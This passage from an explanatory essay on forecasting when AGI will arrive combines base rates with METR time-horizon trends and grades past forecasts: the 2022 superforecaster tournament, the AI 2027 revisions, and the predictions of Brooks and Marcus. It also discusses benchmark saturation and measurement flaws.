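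So the measured trend shouldn't replace the base rate entirely. The two can be combined with the odds formula. Between $f = 1/300$ and Laplace's rule, the ten-year chance runs from 2.6% to 12.3%, a factor of about five in odds. Suppose someone thinks that three years of such rapid growth in the horizon are ten times as likely if AGI is less than ten years away as if it isn't. Then her 2.6% becomes 21%, and the 12.3% of someone who used Laplace's rule becomes 58%. If she thinks the growth only twice as likely, her figure rises to about 5%, and her choice of $f$ still matters more than the measurements do. (Anyone who started from Davidson's computing-based prior should use a smaller ratio, because growth in computing caused part of the growth in the horizon and is already in the prior.)

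The size of that ratio is again a matter of judgement, but future measurements can inform it. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. If METR builds a set of longer tasks and finds in 2028 that the best systems still fail at half of those that take a person a week, people who relied on the trend should move much of the way back towards the base rate.

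## How the forecasts have turned out so far

About a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AGI already exists. For everyone else, it's too early to judge forecasts of when it will arrive. But people have also forecast when AI would reach smaller steps, such as scores on particular tests, and many of those dates have passed.

### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

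Four of these were about how well AI would do on difficult tests. MATH is a set of competition problems for school students, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages. The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

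| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 2.3% probability should happen about one time in 43, so the Olympiad result alone could be bad luck. But AI beat expectations on all four. If the results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. They probably weren't, since faster progress in language models would have raised every score at once. If they are counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only about 3, the fourth root of 65.

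Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, where the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Anyone who trusts experts on AI because of this tournament therefore needs to know whether they were better informed or just more hopeful.

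Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

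### The later panel

The institute's newer panel of experts has made the same kind of error. Its median forecast for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a collection of very difficult programming problems, was 14%, and a system has since scored 33%. The comparison is imperfect because the collection changes over time, and scores on different sets of problems aren't exactly equivalent.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes four times out of five. The median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours 6 minutes by May. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 3.4 hours about two weeks after that, making the forecast roughly seven months too slow. Measurements at this length are uncertain, which could change that estimate by a month or two.

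### Grading *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo had a good record before he helped to write *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the first four years. He expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't materialise. (Scott Alexander, who wrote this assessment, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*.)

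*AI 2027* has many dated entries, which makes it unusually easy to grade. In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland graded its predictions for 2025, and the AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that takes

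$$\frac{23}{0.65} \approx 35 \text{ months},$$

which is March 2028, and at 75% it takes about 31 months, or until late 2027. The graders were marking their own work, but they did conclude that they had been too fast.

Their forecasts have since moved both later and earlier. In *Timelines Forecast*, published alongside the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a substantial chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027, and a month later Lifland lowered his estimate. By January 2026 the team expected fully autonomous coding around the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The Romanian news site HotNews.ro reported in *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Three months later he was moving his dates earlier again.

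The later forecasts use two milestones. An Automated Coder exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Expected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
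| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April shift partly to the strong performance of new systems and partly to a change in the forecasters' methods. They had switched to a new version of METR's test on which horizons grow faster, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions. Growth was about 1.2 times as fast on the new version, which would by itself reduce a doubling time of 5.5 months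 to 4.6. With only seven systems, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.02 to 1.39, so the new test might account for almost none of Kokotajlo's revision or for all of it. The new test may well be more accurate, but any part of the revision that came from switching tests isn't evidence that AI progress sped up.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. In August they added two other methods. The one they prefer estimates how much AI already speeds up programmers and extends that trend, and the other uses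 AI companies' revenue.

The team's forecast moved again in November, after METR researchers had spent months investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The researchers estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7 ($2^{0.8}$). That would put this part of their original scenario five months ahead of schedule. If the other predictions were still running at 75% of the scenario's pace, they were about five months behind.

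The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.4 at the top. In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up software progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026, so at 1.2 Anthropic would still be behind the scenario. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Their forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, so if companies or governments did that, a late arrival wouldn't count against the forecast.

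The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report whose main finding they could have inferred from months of announcements by the companies.

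Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has also had to revise in both directions. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was less than half that, so in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) roughly halved the chance he gave to AI research becoming fully automated within three years. But Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt later expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, whether one counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Greenblatt gives this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a forecast that is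 still open.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and the middle of 2026, while AI systems' scores on most tests were rising. In July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put it in August 2028. A forecast like this moves a little later each year that the event doesn't happen. The question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a version of the Turing test based on a discontinued competition. Some forecasters may expect capable systems soon but doubt that anyone will arrange the tests.

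### Sceptics who gave dates

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Few enthusiasts have done the same. In many of the predictions, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

Brooks's forecasts about machines that move around in the world have held up well. He predicted that driverless taxis would operate in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, when some car companies were promising them much sooner. At the end of 2024, Waymo was selling driverless rides to the public in three cities.

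Brooks's record on language is harder to judge. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2023 of a conversational program that kept track of long-term context and didn't fall into obvious repetition. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. It could keep track of only a few thousand words, so Brooks can fairly claim that it didn't meet his description. Either way, his date was very close. He also predicted that people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and in 2024 he decided that large language models were it. They did become the next big thing in 2023, but they are a form of deep learning, so by a strict reading this prediction hasn't come true yet.

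A "no earlier than" prediction is also easy to get right by choosing an early date. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2018" beside everything on the list couldn't have been wrong. Brooks was bolder than that, but his correct "no earlier than" predictions show only that he wasn't too pessimistic. Only the predictions that also have a latest date can show whether he was too optimistic, and there are fewer of those.

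In March 2024, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and one of the best-known critics of language models, listed his predictions for the year. He expected seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, a price war, no lasting advantage for any company, no reliable fix for made-up answers, and modest profits. All of this was roughly right. He also expected no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. GPT-5 didn't come out that year, but OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

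For 2025 he predicted that AGI wouldn't arrive, contrary to Elon Musk's claims, and that AI agents would attract endless hype but stay unreliable outside narrow uses. The first prediction was right by most definitions of AGI, and the second was largely right. He suggested with less confidence that the valuations of the major AI companies might start to fall that year, but OpenAI's roughly tripled between October 2024 and October 2025.

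Most of these successes are predictions that something wouldn't happen within a year or so. The rule that assumes no change also did well in the 2022 tournament, without using any information about AI. Marcus deserves more credit for predicting the price war, because that was a change. He took a bigger risk in May 2022, when he offered to bet Musk $100,000 about what AI would be unable to do in 2029, which is still three years away. His five tests included understanding a film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs and cooking competently in a stranger's kitchen.

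### How fast the benchmarks fell

Some of the tests that AI has recently mastered were designed to stay difficult for a long time. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it was no longer hard enough to distinguish between the best systems.

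ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% at the test's release in March 2026. In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

These scores rule out one sceptical position, that language models had more or less stopped improving. But test designers usually discard problems that current systems can already solve, so scores on a new test start low. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Scores have risen from 5% to 95% on many tests, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each new case as a fresh sign that machine intelligence is close.

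The scores have other problems, which don't all push in the same direction:

- **Faulty problems.** Epoch found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all its tiers. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, 5% of the whole set would still be only about 9% of the sound ones, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.
- **Leaks.** In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that it had helped to compile. It examined 138 that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, so a model that wrote only correct code might score about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.
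- **The harness.** A model takes a test through a harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other systems. The higher one is still evidence of what a company can get the model to do.

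Landgrebe and Smith cite faults like these in their case against AGI, but some faults lower scores and others raise them, so their effect has to be judged separately for each test.

Another difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from one source. Costa assembled 71 quantitative results on AI progress up to August 2026, and 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. He stresses that this was a selected sample. But if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all 52 results share that flaw, and it would be a mistake to count them as 52 separate confirmations of a trend. Only seven of the 62 systems in his audit had both a METR horizon and a public estimate of the computing power used to train them, so forecasts that assume computing power drives the horizon rely on those seven systems.

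In a METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure even as they improve.

### Tests and ordinary work

The most direct challenge to the trend in time horizons comes from AI companies' own records. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their employees gave to AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would have taken a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on general capability scores and METR's measurements are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

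Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code. An engineer who already knows it may finish up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applies, a three- or fourfold gap remains. Real work is also messier than a test that a computer can mark. Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI, and nobody outside the companies knows whether those tasks are a fair sample of their work.

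A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons in ordinary work also doubled every four months, they would reach today's test horizons in 20 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October 2026. If that continues, forecasts based on test horizons will become less accurate each year. However, five months is a short period, and OpenAI changed its method between its two published sets of figures.

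These figures are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but both could be right. They describe different companies. AI could also speed up a company's research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks, while still being far from replacing its researchers because it can't do long tasks alone. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

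### Which way the errors lean

Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, including those by the superforecasters, the experts in the tournament and the institute's newer panel. Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have more often been too high. Driverless taxis arrived later than forecast, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year, and ordinary work at OpenAI has lagged behind the charts. HLMI requires both high ability and cheap, reliable work in every setting, so a forecaster can't correct her date for it just by moving it earlier.

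A known lean is still worth correcting, because a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise. If $P_0$ is her probability today and $P_1$ her probability next year, then

$$P_0 = E[P_1].$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an AI will pass some test by 2028, but thinks she is equally likely to say 30% or 50% next year. The average is 40%, so she should say 40% now. The date AI Impacts respondents give for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier in every survey since 2016, which suggests that researchers may have been correcting too little each time. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates both earlier and later, as one would expect of forecasters who respond to news. Its revisions are very large, so at least some of its dates must have been very wrong.

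### From four years to several decades

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants in its tournament who were more accurate over a few years had different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found almost no relationship. This is weak evidence about AI forecasts, since only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not help with predicting AI. Still, the tournament's short-run results don't show whose long-run forecasts to trust.

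The resolved questions can also be used to test views of AI progress instead of people. Suppose one view expects fast progress and gives a 25% chance to results like those in the tournament, while another expects slow progress and gives them 10%. These are close to the experts' and superforecasters' averages. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should now give the fast view

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 71\%.$$

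If the chance of machine intelligence by 2050 is 70% on the fast view and 30% on the slow view (illustrative figures), her own probability rises from 50% to about 59%. Even if the tournament had proved the fast view right, her probability would rise only to 70%, because people can agree about the pace of the last four years and still disagree about what remains to be done. LeCun, for example, could accept every score in the table and still think language models lack something essential.

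A few years of results can count much more heavily against a short-range forecast than a long-range one. If nothing like a Superhuman AI Researcher exists at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the AI Futures Project will have been wrong about the central claim of its November forecast. The same outcome would be little evidence against a forecast of HLMI in 2042.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, close to the odds they gave the Olympiad gold. The institute also plans to check whether the most accurate forecasters over five to eight years have different long-run views from the rest.
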